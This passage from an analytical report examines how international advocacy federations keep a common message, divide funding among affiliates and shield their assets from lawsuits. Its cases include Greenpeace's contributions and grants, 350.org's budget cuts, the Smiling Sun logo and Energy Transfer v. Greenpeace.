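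However, Alonso and colleagues also find that managers tell an independent headquarters more than they tell each other, so it can know more about local conditions than the divisions know about one another. Letting one division decide for all is sometimes best, but only if it has more private information than the others, managers are not too biased towards their own divisions, and coordination matters a great deal. In a campaign, the affiliate whose national politics are hardest to read from outside might then write the common demand. A central body can also pay for its own opinion polls in each country, which makes exaggeration easier to spot.

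### What Amnesty and Greenpeace offices promoted

Luxon and Wong looked for this kind of compromise in a paired study of Amnesty International and Greenpeace. Wendy Wong also devised the three-part division of power described earlier. They combined case studies with data collected from the organizations' websites in the summer of 2013. For every national office with a site in English or French, they recorded which campaigns the office promoted.

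For each international campaign, Luxon and Wong noted whether a national office had taken it up. They counted a national campaign as independent if the international office's site did not list it. In both organizations they found a balance between global unity and local diversity, in which the centre set the agenda and the national offices decided how to carry it out.

The study's coding rule probably makes Amnesty's national offices look more independent than they were. Several national sites listed torture as a campaign when the secretariat's site did not, so the study counted those campaigns as independent, even though torture had been one of Amnesty's main subjects for forty years. Some of the other campaigns it counted as independent, including two each in Togo and Senegal, also appeared on other national sites.

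Other features of the study may make the organizations look more united than they are. The sample left out offices that published only in German, Dutch or Chinese. Such offices have to translate the centre's text, so they can't reuse it as easily as offices that work in English or French, the dominant languages in both organizations. Websites also show what an office has chosen to promote, but not what its spokespeople say under pressure, when contradictions are most likely. Amnesty and Greenpeace both have strong centres, so the study cannot show how much unity a looser federation achieves.

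### A common message without a headquarters

Opponents of nuclear power shared one message across dozens of countries with hardly any central organization. In April 1975 Anne Lund, a 21-year-old Danish activist, drew a smiling red sun on a yellow background and surrounded it with the words "Nuclear power? No thanks" in Danish. Her group, the Organisation for Information on Nuclear Power (OOA), needed a symbol for a demonstration. In Der Spiegel's *The Origin of the Anti-Nuclear Emblem* (2011), Lund recalled choosing a sun because it was "above party politics". The group wanted something cheerful and, above all, polite.

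The badge first appeared at a May Day festival in Aarhus, and foreign groups soon asked for it in their own languages. According to Divergences' *Smiling Sun History* (2012), the OOA produced about 36 million items between 1975 and 1985, and the slogan eventually appeared in more than 50 languages. Lund's own figure is about 20 million stickers and badges.

Lund signed the rights to the Smiling Sun logo over to the OOA, which registered it as a trademark to keep businesses, political parties and supporters of nuclear power from using it. The OOA dissolved in 2000 and left the rights to a small foundation that exists only to protect the logo. *Use and protection of the Smiling Sun logo* (2006), a letter from the foundation and the World Information Service on Energy (WISE), allows any anti-nuclear group to use the symbol in its campaigns if it keeps the basic wording in its own language. The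 letter also rules out an exclamation mark, because "no thanks" is meant as a considered answer to a question.

Groups also had a financial reason to keep to the common logo, because a local group that drew its own would have had to give up a popular badge. The OOA printed the badges in bulk and sold them cheaply to campaign groups, which resold them at a profit. According to WISE's *History Smiling Sun*, the OOA decided from the start that the income should go to its autonomous local groups instead of its central office.

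The owner's control was far from complete. From 1978 some foreign groups made their own sun logos, and the OOA could not keep track of them. By 2006 misuse seemed to be increasing. The foundation could enforce its trademark only against misuse it knew about, and it relied on volunteers to find it, so it was asking campaigners to send reports.

The sun logo worked across so many countries partly because it didn't specify how quickly to close existing reactors, what should replace them or whether to occupy a building site. Danish and German campaigners disagreed about such things. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the Danish OOA criticized the protesters at Wyhl, the site of a planned German reactor, for failing to propose other sources of energy. The OOA preferred information campaigns and dialogue. The logo nevertheless became a familiar sight at German demonstrations.

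Groups in different countries can oppose the same technology without a central body that gives orders. A treaty campaign needs more detailed agreement, because governments will ask which activities the treaty should ban, who should inspect them and when it should take effect. If the groups have agreed only on a slogan, the answers will depend on which campaigners are at the meeting.

### The risk of sharing a name

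A scandal at one affiliate affects the others that share its name. If 15 affiliates each have an independent 2% chance per year of a scandal serious enough to make news abroad, the chance of at least one such scandal in a year is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. An affiliate with no scandal of its own still has about a 25% chance of having to answer for one at the other 14.

The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody keeps such a record. If better training and supervision halved it, the joint risk would fall to about 14%. The affiliates' risks are also probably not independent, because a war or an election can put every affiliate under the same pressure in the same week. That makes scandals more likely to fall in the same year, so the number of years without one may rise. The calculation also leaves out scandals caused by an international account that belongs to no affiliate.

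Fridays for Future had trouble keeping a common message across countries. In 2023 the German Jewish newspaper Jüdische Allgemeine obtained the complete chat history of the activists who ran the movement's international Twitter account. According to its article *Fridays for Future's Tweets against Israel* (2023), the account had almost 150,000 followers, but the movement had never formally authorized it to speak for everyone. About 50 activists belonged to the chat, and fewer than a dozen, none of them elected, decided most of what the account published. Anyone in the chat could propose a post, and three or four votes in favour were often enough to publish it.

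In January 2023 the account accused Israel of apartheid and ended its post with "Yallah Intifada!", which many readers in Germany understood as a call for violence against Jews. The German group replied that the account did not speak for it. The newspaper traced the post to an activist whom the German group expelled that year. He denied having a central role in the account and said the accusations behind his expulsion were contrived. The expulsion did not remove him from the international chat, where the German group had no authority.

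At the end of January, three-quarters of the chat members who voted agreed to post only essential material on the Middle East and other controversial subjects for a while. The account still posted about the conflict fairly often, and the group had no sanction for members who ignored the policy.

The larger dispute began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel began bombing Gaza. A post on the movement's international Instagram account, run separately from the Twitter account, accused Israel of ethnic cleansing and western media of hiding Palestinian deaths. The German group had already condemned the Hamas attack and called on supporters to attend solidarity marches. It said nobody had told it about the post in advance, according to The Irish Times' *Pressure builds on German Fridays for Future over Thunberg Gaza claims* (2023).

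Luisa Neubauer, the German group's best-known member, said that the international organization did not speak for the national groups, and that the national groups could do little more than distance themselves from it. The Central Council of Jews in Germany disagreed and called for a "real decoupling", including a new name.

The national groups did not divide neatly into two camps. The National's *Gaza war splits Greta Thunberg's climate movement* (2023) reported that the Swedish group condemned what it called the ethnic cleansing of Palestinians, but also violence by both Israel and Hamas, antisemitism and Islamophobia. *Thunberg reiterates support for Palestinians after criticism* recounts that the group later defended its position by arguing that Fridays for Future had always been a movement for justice and therefore political. The German group's position also had critics on the left, including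 activists quoted in The New Arab's *German climate movement falling apart over Palestine* who thought the German climate movement was conforming to its government's view of Israel.

Activists who see climate and Palestinian rights as one struggle regard silence on Palestinian rights as taking a side, so they do not see speaking only about the climate as a neutral compromise. The January vote came close to such a compromise. A central body with firm control of the accounts could have stopped the posts, but only by overruling many of the movement's own members.

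Neubauer set a narrower condition. According to The Algemeiner's *Climate Change Activist Group Founded by Greta Thunberg Splits Over Pro-Hamas Messages*, the German group would have nothing to do with the global accounts until no single group could use them for what Neubauer called disinformation and hate. Requiring several national groups to approve any post on a contested subject would meet that condition without an international board.

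DW later described the dispute as perhaps the most serious blow to the movement, at least in Germany. The damage is hard to separate from the movement's other problems. Dieter Rucht, a protest researcher DW consulted, thought that Fridays for Future had also lost media visibility compared with Last Generation, a more disruptive group, and that both groups had largely exhausted their potential.

Coalitions also struggle to keep a common message, though each member has less at stake. At the UN climate talks in December 2023, Climate Action Network gave Israel its mocking Fossil of the Day award. The Oeko-Institut, a German research institute and one of the network's more than 1,500 members, had warned against linking climate work to the conflict and took no part in the decision. It publicly distanced itself from the award, and because it already had its own name and reputation, it did not have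 to separate itself from a shared one.

### Whether divergence helps

Some campaigners argue that contradictory messages are an advantage, because extreme groups make moderate ones look reasonable. The radical flank effect is researchers' term for the change in support for moderate groups caused by the presence of more extreme ones. It can be positive, if people contrast the groups, or negative, if they associate the moderates with the extreme groups.

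Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on the climate. Participants first read about a fictional group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the radical version of the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars.

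Support for the moderate climate group averaged 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when it used peaceful ones. The difference is about 0.14 of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions, and the effect in the animal rights experiment was about the same size. The radical group lost support, and support for wider climate policies did not measurably change.

Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment. Message discipline in a federation mainly concerns demands, and the experiments give no reason to expect a movement to gain from affiliates that ask governments for different things. They do suggest that it may gain a little from groups that protest in different ways.

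Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easier to notice than in ordinary life. Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to real conditions by studying a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Social Change Lab found that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

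The rise of 2.6 percentage points is weaker evidence than the link with awareness of Just Stop Oil. The protests coincided with the UN climate talks in Egypt, and news about the talks could have raised support for any environmental group. A one-point increase in awareness was associated with a 0.09-point increase in support. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so this link would account for about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in support. Even this link may not be causal, because people who follow climate news closely may hear more about both groups, and the survey encouraged respondents to compare them. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies, and if anything the relationship was slightly negative. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) later published the study as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support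 for Moderate Organizations*.

Later experiments have been less consistent. In Dasch, Bellm and colleagues' *The Radical Flank* (2024), participants read invented newspaper articles about two groups in one movement. Among 485 people in Britain, support for a peaceful group protesting over university catering rose by half a standard deviation when the other group was violent. Among 455 people in the United States who read about fracking, support for the peaceful group did not rise significantly overall, and the violent group lost support because of the comparison.

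*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane, 2025) then repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03, practically zero. This result casts doubt on an effect as large as 0.5 in that population, but the sample was so small that an effect of 0.14 would have been almost impossible to detect.

| Study | Sample | Change in support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | About 1,100 online participants | +0.14 standard deviations |
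| Simpson and colleagues, climate | About 1,650 online participants | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Social Change Lab, Just Stop Oil | 1,415 British adults, surveyed twice | +2.6 percentage points, with no control group |
| Dasch and colleagues, catering | 485 British participants | +0.50 standard deviations |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 American participants | +0.16 standard deviations, not significant |
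| Kane, catering | 127 American participants | +0.03 standard deviations, not significant |

Researchers also disagree about whether radical protest harms the wider cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that actions such as damaging infrastructure lowered support for climate policies and willingness to join the movement, and it found no gain for a moderate group. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues found in two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, that disruptive protest turned people against the activists but not against the movement. Joly's survey experiment on mass obstruction similarly found that people disliked the tactic but didn't change their minds about the protesters' goals. The studies examined different tactics in different countries,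 which may explain some of the disagreement.

Just Stop Oil became well known but struggled to communicate its demand. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) report asking 250 people about the group in July 2023. The sample was not nationally representative, but 83% had heard of the group and only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. In April 2022, 19 of the 27 Guardian articles that mentioned the group stated its demand clearly, compared with only two of 34 in June 2023. By then, most coverage was about the disruption and how to punish it.

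Politicians also tried to erase the contrast with radicals that is supposed to help moderates. Grant Shapps, then Britain's energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues expect any benefit to moderates to shrink if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one.

All of these studies compared groups with different names, and Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were easy to tell apart. If two affiliates of one federation behaved as differently as those groups did, their shared name would make the public more likely to judge them together, even without opponents linking them. A federation that wants the possible benefit of a radical flank therefore has good reason to leave radical action to groups with other names.

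## Raising and dividing money

Donors also respond to a shared name, so groups that use one need to agree on who may ask for money and who may spend it. Equal votes give small affiliates less protection if one large affiliate pays most of the bills.

### Three funding routes

Under a levy, affiliates raise money in their own countries and pay a share to the central body. Large affiliates gain power because the centre cannot easily replace their payments. They rarely need to make threats, because an international director planning next year's budget already knows which national board's support the centre needs. The levy also benefits the centre, which can draw on donors in several economies without recruiting them itself.

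Under central grant-making, the central body raises the money and passes some of it on. It can choose which countries to work in, attach conditions and end a grant. An affiliate that depends on these grants may have a full vote in the assembly but hesitate to use it against the office that pays its staff. Its income also falls when the centre raises less, even if its own supporters give as much as ever.

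Under direct funding, foundations and wealthy individuals give to each part of the movement separately. National groups then depend less on the centre and more on their donors. A foundation can double the size of one affiliate and give nothing to another without consulting the federation. Some donors may also have interests in the technology, as do people who made their money from AI and fund campaigns about it.

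Many organizations combine these routes. A centre that collects a levy and makes grants from it relies on its rich affiliates for income and has poor affiliates that depend on its grants. The terms of a gift also matter, because a central body with plenty of money restricted to forest projects may still be unable to cover administrative costs such as an accountant's salary.

### A levy on five affiliates

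Suppose five affiliates earn €10 million, €4 million, €2 million, €1 million and €0.5 million a year, and each pays 25% to the centre. The centre receives €4.375 million, and the largest affiliate supplies €2.5 million of it, or 57%. If that affiliate withholds half its payment, the centre loses €1.25 million, or 29% of its income. If the smallest affiliate leaves, the centre loses less than 3% of its income.

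The other four affiliates would struggle to cover the shortfall. Together they earn €7.5 million, so they would have to pay almost 42% of their income instead of 25%. A reserve equal to three months of the centre's income would cover the shortfall for ten to eleven months.

The poorest affiliates could suffer most. Suppose the centre normally spends €3 million on its own work and grants the remaining €1.375 million to the two smallest affiliates, giving them a combined €2.5 million to spend after they pay the levy. If the centre keeps spending €3 million on its own work during the dispute, it can grant them only €0.125 million, and their combined budget halves to €1.25 million even though they are not involved in the dispute.

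A federation could limit the danger by capping each affiliate's contribution at a third of the total. In this example, the largest affiliate would then pay about €0.94 million, and the centre's income would fall by 36%. The cap would cost the centre more every year than the withheld payment it guards against. Helping the smaller affiliates raise more is a better protection, but it takes years.

### Greenpeace's contributions and grants

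Greenpeace's levy is spread more evenly than the one in the example, though Germany still dominates. In 2025, national organizations paid Greenpeace International €109.7 million, which was 94% of its income and up from €100.0 million in 2024. Germany paid €35.9 million, almost a third of the contributions, and provided about four-fifths of the increase.

| Greenpeace organization | Paid to the centre, 2025 (€ million) | Received in grants, 2025 (€ million) |
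|---|---|---|
| Germany | 35.9 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| France | 9.6 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| United States | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| East Asia | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 0 | 6.6 |
| South East Asia | 0 | 6.4 |
| Africa | 0 | 4.3 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0 | 3.4 |
| All organizations | 109.7 | 34.5 |

If Greenpeace Germany withheld half its contribution, the central body would lose about €18 million, more than half of what it granted to all national and regional organizations that year. Greenpeace Germany is also a major creditor. By the end of 2025 it had lent the central body €10.6 million, mostly for a new ship, and one of its loans is secured on the Rainbow Warrior. It has one vote in the Council, like any other voting affiliate.

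Greenpeace Germany's position is limited because it uses the Greenpeace name under licence, so a quarrel over money could put its fundraising at risk. The money also comes from a broad base. According to Greenpeace International's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Greenpeace organizations take no money from governments or companies and rely on individuals and private foundations. Most of those donors give to a national organization, so their relationship is with that organization.

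Each affiliate uses a common formula to agree its contribution with the centre before the year begins. Payment can come much later, partly because charity laws restrict when and how donations may leave a country. At the end of 2025 affiliates owed the centre €26.3 million, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, although they paid part of it early in 2026. The centre set aside €1.9 million for contributions it might never collect, because some affiliates had unstable finances or faced legal limits on sending cash abroad. A centre that depends on affiliates' contributions can therefore run short of money even if no affiliate is deliberately withholding payment.

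The five largest recipients of grants, Brazil, South East Asia, Africa, East Asia, and the Middle East and North Africa, received 72% of the total. Canada and New Zealand, two of the richer affiliates, also received more than they paid in. About €28.3 million of the grants was support that the centre and the affiliates agree on every year. The other €6.2 million went to locally run campaigns that served global priorities. These campaign grants give the centre more influence over what an office works on.

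Grants fell by 18% in 2025 even though contributions rose by 10%. Greenpeace Africa, which paid no contribution, received 30% less than in 2024. The centre finished the year with a surplus of €13.2 million and earmarked €14 million of its reserves to cover about three months of operating costs. Larger reserves protect every office from a sudden loss of income, but the offices that depend on grants had less to spend in 2025.

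The centre also lends affiliates money to recruit donors, usually at 0.25% interest. The loans total only €2.2 million, but an affiliate with enough donors to pay its own staff depends less on grants.

### When central support helps

Support from the rest of a federation does not help every campaign. Plourde (2022), in *The geographic scope of environmental problems and the impact of internal support*, analysed 102 protests and direct actions by Greenpeace organizations in Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Britain in 1999 and 2000. The data came from an inventory that two Greenpeace investigators had compiled for the board. Three people unconnected with Greenpeace compared the aim of each action with its outcome and judged about 30% of the actions successful. Of these, 22 had clearly changed a company's practices or public policy.

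Plourde counted an action as supported if the international office or another national organization took part, for instance by sending experts, climbers or a ship. The analysis adjusted for campaign budgets, public support, experience and the type of target. On average, supported actions were 14 percent more likely to succeed than similar unsupported actions.

Support helped when the problem crossed borders, as with shipments of plutonium or imports of genetically modified soya, but actions on a problem within one country, such as protecting a German forest, did better without it. The size of these differences is uncertain. Some of the model's coefficients are so large that one group, apparently the unsupported actions on international problems, probably had almost no successes. With only 102 cases, a few different outcomes could have changed the estimates considerably.

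Plourde's interviews suggest why outside help can backfire. One German campaigner recalled that a forest expert made the group look like strangers in Bavaria because the expert had a Hamburg accent and did not know the local mayor. Others mentioned language barriers, time zones and the extra work of planning with another office.

Help also came with conditions. When the Dutch organization planned a protest against gas drilling in the Wadden Sea, a coastal area shared with Germany and Denmark, it asked its counterparts in both countries to join. They declined because the protest did not fit their priorities. The international office was willing to help but wanted to talk about climate change, while the Dutch campaigners wanted to focus on the dangers of drilling. The protest was about drilling, and the international office put on a climate exhibition aboard the Rainbow Warrior.

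The result could partly reflect which actions received help. Offices may have asked for support when they already expected to win, or lent it only to promising campaigns. Plourde could not rule this out statistically, but letters and interviews suggested that offices mostly asked because they lacked resources or wanted to keep their activists motivated. Half of the actions were German, and all five organizations were in rich countries close to Amsterdam. The study is therefore better evidence about sending people and ships to a protest than about paying for a permanent office in Brazil.

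### 350.org's central budget

350.org raises money centrally and spends most of it on its own staff and programmes. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it received $9.0 million from individuals and $8.0 million from foundations and other grants in its 2025 financial year. Total revenue fell from $19.7 million to $16.9 million, while spending fell only from $22.9 million to $21.9 million. The group covered the difference from its savings, and its net assets fell from $9.7 million to $4.7 million. Donors had restricted the use of $2.9 million of that, and the remaining $1.8 million was enough for about a month of spending.

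In November 2025, 350.org's executive director, Anne Jellema, announced in *Time for Change* (2025) that the group would cut about 30% of its staff and work in fewer countries. Colman (2025) reported in *Green group 350.org suspends US operations* on a letter in which the group described a 25% drop in income across its 2025 and 2026 financial years. The group temporarily suspended its programmes in the United States and some other countries, but kept three American posts.

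A central budget let 350.org choose new priorities for the whole organization at once. A federation funded by a levy could not have closed its American affiliate to save money, because the affiliate would have had its own board and donors. But the groups that worked with 350.org had little protection from the decision. In *Response to 350.org Suspending U.S. Operations* (2025), 350 Seattle expressed shock at the abrupt end of decade-long partnerships.

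350 Seattle carried on as before because it was legally and financially independent. McClenty (2025), who directs MN350 in Minnesota, assured supporters that its staff and campaigns would continue. Bell (2025) gave the same assurance on behalf of the Massachusetts group in *350 Mass' Work for Climate Justice Will Continue*. SanDiego350 describes the American groups as loose affiliates that receive no funding or direction from 350.org.

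About 15 of the largest American groups also belong to the 350 Network Council, which is also independent of 350.org. The council raises money and distributes it to its members and other local groups through shared decisions. The American groups therefore had a second source of grants when the central body withdrew.

The local groups' statements are a favourable sample, because each came from an established group with a reason to reassure its donors. A small group that had relied on 350.org's training or staff would be less likely to issue a press release. Still, the statements show the value of separate fundraising, since a brand licence or a vote would not have kept a campaigner employed in Seattle after the central money ran out.

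350.org has shrunk but is still active internationally. In November 2026 it campaigned at the UN climate talks in Antalya (Quijano 2026, *No final outcome at COP31*). Its latest annual report lists 164 permanent staff in 29 countries and 407 local groups, although the staff figure may date from before the cuts.

On leaving 350.org's executive team, Gastal (2025) argued in *Closing a chapter, my hope intact* that a large community of individual supporters would make such groups more resilient than relying on institutions does. The accounts offer some support for this, since income from individuals fell by 9% in the 2025 financial year, while income from grants fell by 15%. A 9% fall is still serious for an organization with a month of free reserves.

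### The Freeze Campaign's poor centre

The American Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign of the 1980s had the opposite problem. Its local groups were strong, but its national office was short of money. The campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. International Disarmament Institute News' *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* traces the campaign to local groups that had opposed nuclear power plants in the late 1970s. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, environmentalists and peace activists saw that they could work together.

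Many of these groups had their own supporters before the campaign had a national office. The campaign put its first national clearinghouse in St. Louis, away from the established lobbying organizations in Washington, and expected it to serve the local groups. Those groups paid for their own work and contributed little to the national office, which sought money from foundations and large donors and through postal appeals. These appeals could easily reach people who had just given to a local group.

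National staff had to show large donors progress in Congress, and moving to Washington brought them closer to it. Local volunteers, who had built the campaign through town meetings and referendums, often wanted money and attention to stay with organizing. Neither level gave the other enough money to direct its work, so neither could settle the disagreement.

In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older peace organization that raised money by mail and through paid door-to-door canvassers. The merger connected the Freeze's local groups to a national fundraising operation, although some local activists feared that the professionals would take over. By then the campaign had lost much of the public's attention. Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984 and the return to arms talks would have hurt its income under any structure, so the decline cannot be attributed to how it divided its money.

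### Where to spend it

One argument for spending money where it was raised is that it keeps donors giving. People who give to Greenpeace Germany expect to see Greenpeace at work in Germany, and an affiliate that becomes less visible at home will eventually raise less for everybody. In the five-affiliate example, suppose the centre increases the levy from 25% to 40%. If the largest affiliate has to cut so much local work that its income falls below €6.25 million, the centre will receive less from it than before. Local spending also draws on knowledge that a distant office lacks, which helps with the national problems in Plourde's study.

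The argument for spending money where decisions are made is that donors often live in other countries. Greenpeace raises most of its money in Western Europe, but governments elsewhere decide what happens to the Amazon or the forests of Indonesia. If every affiliate kept what it raised, the movement would be strongest wherever people could best afford to donate. This could prevent an international agreement, because the government whose consent matters most may rule a country with hardly any donors.

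A country's importance alone, however, is a poor guide to where money should go. The American government matters more to the climate than almost any other, yet 350.org cut its national programme there because Jellema saw more potential for progress in cities and states, where independent groups were already at work. Funders need to know where another million would change a decision, and campaigners often misjudge this. A levy that leaves some money in each country protects against such mistakes better than a single central budget does.

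Plourde's results mostly concern outsiders who joined a particular protest, so they are limited evidence against sending money abroad. A long-term grant can pay local people who know the mayor and have the right accent. Critics can still accuse the local office of being foreign-funded, and some governments restrict foreign funding by law. Even so, moving money between countries is easier to justify than moving campaigners.

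On balance, a federation should spend where it can change decisions, up to the point where sending money there begins to reduce what it raises at home. Greenpeace's grants in 2025 equaled 31% of the contributions it received. Nobody has published a test of whether a higher share would win more campaigns, and the affiliates that know their donors best would also have to pay for the increase.

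## Legal liability and state pressure

A movement that keeps its money in several national groups makes it harder for any one court to take. Asset separation means holding money in distinct legal entities so that a judgment against one does not reach the others. Shipping companies similarly register each vessel to its own subsidiary.

### How asset separation works and fails

If five entities hold €2 million each and a court orders one of them to pay €6 million, that entity loses its €2 million and probably closes. The other four keep their €8 million, and the plaintiff never collects the remaining €4 million. A single organization with the same €10 million would have to pay the full €6 million.

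Separation does not reduce what the movement pays when the losing entity can pay the whole judgment. It also protects much less when the plaintiff sues several entities at once. If three of the five lose and the court makes each liable for the full €6 million, the plaintiff can take all the money the three hold. If the court instead divides the sum into €3.6 million, €1.2 million and €1.2 million, the first entity can pay only €2 million of its share, and the movement pays €4.4 million in total.

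| Who faces the €6 million judgment | Movement loses (€ million) | Movement keeps (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One of five separate entities | 2 | 8 |
| Three of the five, with the sum divided | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Three of the five, each liable for everything | 6 | 4 |
| A single organization | 6 | 4 |

A plaintiff can sue several entities by showing that each did something wrong itself, such as conspiring with the others, helping them break the law or signing the same false statement. The plaintiff does not then have to prove that the entities are really one.

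Shared control can also make one organization liable for another's debts. American courts sometimes accept what lawyers call an alter ego claim and treat two entities as one if they have the same managers, mix their money and ignore the formalities of being separate. Common funds weaken the protection of legal separation even without such a claim, because money that affiliates pay into a central reserve belongs to the centre and can be taken to pay its debts. Moving the money elsewhere once a lawsuit is likely seldom helps, since courts can reverse transfers intended to cheat creditors.

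A brand licence can also make the centre liable for an affiliate's actions if it gives the centre power over them. In American franchise cases, courts usually ask whether the brand's owner controlled the particular conduct that caused the harm. A right to protect the name is not normally enough. But an owner that supervises too little can lose its trademark. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Freecycle Network, a nonprofit whose local groups give away unwanted goods, had abandoned its trademarks by failing to control how a Californian group used them. A campaign that licenses its name in the United States therefore has to supervise how affiliates use the name but stay out of their decisions about which sites to blockade.

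### Energy Transfer v. Greenpeace

The most expensive test of asset separation in a campaigning federation began in 2016, when the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe called for protests against the Dakota Access Pipeline, an oil pipeline that it feared would endanger its drinking water. Tens of thousands of people came to the protests near the tribe's reservation in North Dakota. Most protested peacefully, but some confrontations turned violent and the police made hundreds of arrests.

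In August 2017 the pipeline's developer, the Texas company Energy Transfer, sued three Greenpeace entities in federal court under a racketeering law. It also sued BankTrack, a Dutch group that monitors banks, and several others. The court dismissed the case in February 2019. A week later Energy Transfer filed a new one in a North Dakota state court, alleging defamation, interference with its business and damage to property.

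Energy Transfer sued three Greenpeace organizations. Greenpeace Inc. runs campaigns in the United States, Greenpeace Fund raises money and makes grants there, and Greenpeace International is the central body in Amsterdam. AP's *What to know about Greenpeace and the oil pipeline lawsuit* reports that Energy Transfer's lawyer accused Greenpeace of paying professional protesters, organizing training and sending lockboxes, which protesters use to attach themselves to equipment. The Greenpeace groups replied that they had little or no involvement and that the company had no evidence for these claims.

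EarthRights' *Excessive, Unreasonable, and Extreme* (2026) supports Greenpeace's account. EarthRights, a legal advocacy group that wants the judgment overturned, says six Greenpeace Inc. employees were among the thousands who travelled to the protests. It says Greenpeace International's only protest-related act was to join more than 500 other organizations in signing a letter from BankTrack to the pipeline's banks. Greenpeace Fund shared some staff with Greenpeace Inc. but, according to EarthRights, had no connection to the protests. More than a year after the trial, the court had not released a transcript, so outsiders have to judge the evidence from court filings and the reports of the few journalists who attended.

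On 19 March 2025 the jury found all three entities liable for defamation and interference with business. It also found Greenpeace Inc. and Greenpeace International liable for conspiracy, and Greenpeace Inc. alone for trespass, nuisance and related claims. The jury awarded Energy Transfer and the pipeline's owner, Dakota Access LLC, almost $667 million. Greenpeace Inc.'s share was $404 million, according to Miller (2025), and the other two owed about $131 million each.

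Judge James Gion cut the total damages to $345 million in October 2025, for reasons listed in the Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Transfer LP v. Greenpeace International*. Energy Transfer had no interest in the land, so it could not recover for trespass on it. Nobody had shown that protesters disabled equipment for a significant time, and one of the defamation claims duplicated another. Gion also removed all the punitive damages for defamation. The final judgment followed on 27 February 2026.

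| Entity | Defamation ($ million) | Interference with business ($ million) | Property damage and related claims ($ million) | Final judgment ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace Inc. | 16.7 | 47.7 | 151.4 | 215.8 |
| Greenpeace International | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0.9 | 65.2 |
| Greenpeace Fund | 16.7 | 47.7 | 0 | 64.4 |
| All three | 50.0 | 143.1 | 152.3 | 345.4 |

These figures come from EarthRights' breakdown of the judgment and add up to the total in the court's order. Interest of 11% from the date of the verdict adds about $38 million a year.

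Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury pool was biased and the instructions to jurors were wrong. Many residents of Morton County, where the trial took place, had bad memories of the protests, and the local economy depends on energy companies. Gion denied the request on 2 November 2026. KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026) reports that he relied on the jurors' oaths of impartiality and thought the appeal court should address the alleged legal errors. He also rejected a renewed argument that his court had no jurisdiction over Greenpeace International, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

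The same day, Greenpeace USA's *Greenpeace to appeal after North Dakota court denies new trial request* (2026) announced an appeal to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Energy Transfer, which objected to the reduction, has also announced an appeal, so the final sum could rise or fall.

### The countersuit in Amsterdam

Greenpeace calls the case a SLAPP, a lawsuit whose purpose is to burden or silence critics. Anti-SLAPP laws typically let a defendant ask a court to dismiss such a case early and make the plaintiff pay the legal costs. According to EarthRights, 40 American states have one, but North Dakota does not. Energy Transfer rejects the label and says it sued over unlawful conduct, which free speech does not protect. The jury's verdict strengthens the company's position, but a lawsuit can make a valid claim and still seek damages far out of proportion to the harm.

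The European Union adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in 2024, mainly for cases in European courts, but two of its articles deal with lawsuits filed elsewhere. Article 16 lets a member state's courts refuse to enforce a foreign judgment if the case behind it was clearly unfounded or abusive. Article 17 lets the target of an abusive foreign lawsuit sue at home for costs and other damage.

Member states had until 7 May 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and several were late. The Dutch parliament was still considering its bill in June, and the Bundestag was still considering Germany's in August. Greenpeace's *Anti-SLAPP-Richtlinie* (2025) criticizes the German proposal as too weak.

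Greenpeace International sued Energy Transfer in Amsterdam on 11 February 2025, two weeks before the American trial began. It wants the court to declare both American lawsuits abusive and award it damages. Energy Transfer then asked Judge Gion to forbid Greenpeace International from continuing the Dutch case. He refused in September 2025 because he thought the Dutch and American cases raised different issues.

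The North Dakota Supreme Court reversed that decision four to one on 7 May 2026, according to Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota Supreme Court orders judge to halt Dutch suit*. The majority saw the Dutch case as an attempt to cancel the jury's verdict. It told Gion to bar only the claims that depend on finding the North Dakota case baseless, and warned Greenpeace International against reviving "a barred theory under a different label" (quoted in The Texas Lawbook). The chief justice dissented and would have left the matter to Gion.

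Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* criticizes the ruling for controlling which issues a foreign court may consider. It adds that the Dutch case could hardly have interfered with a trial that was already over.

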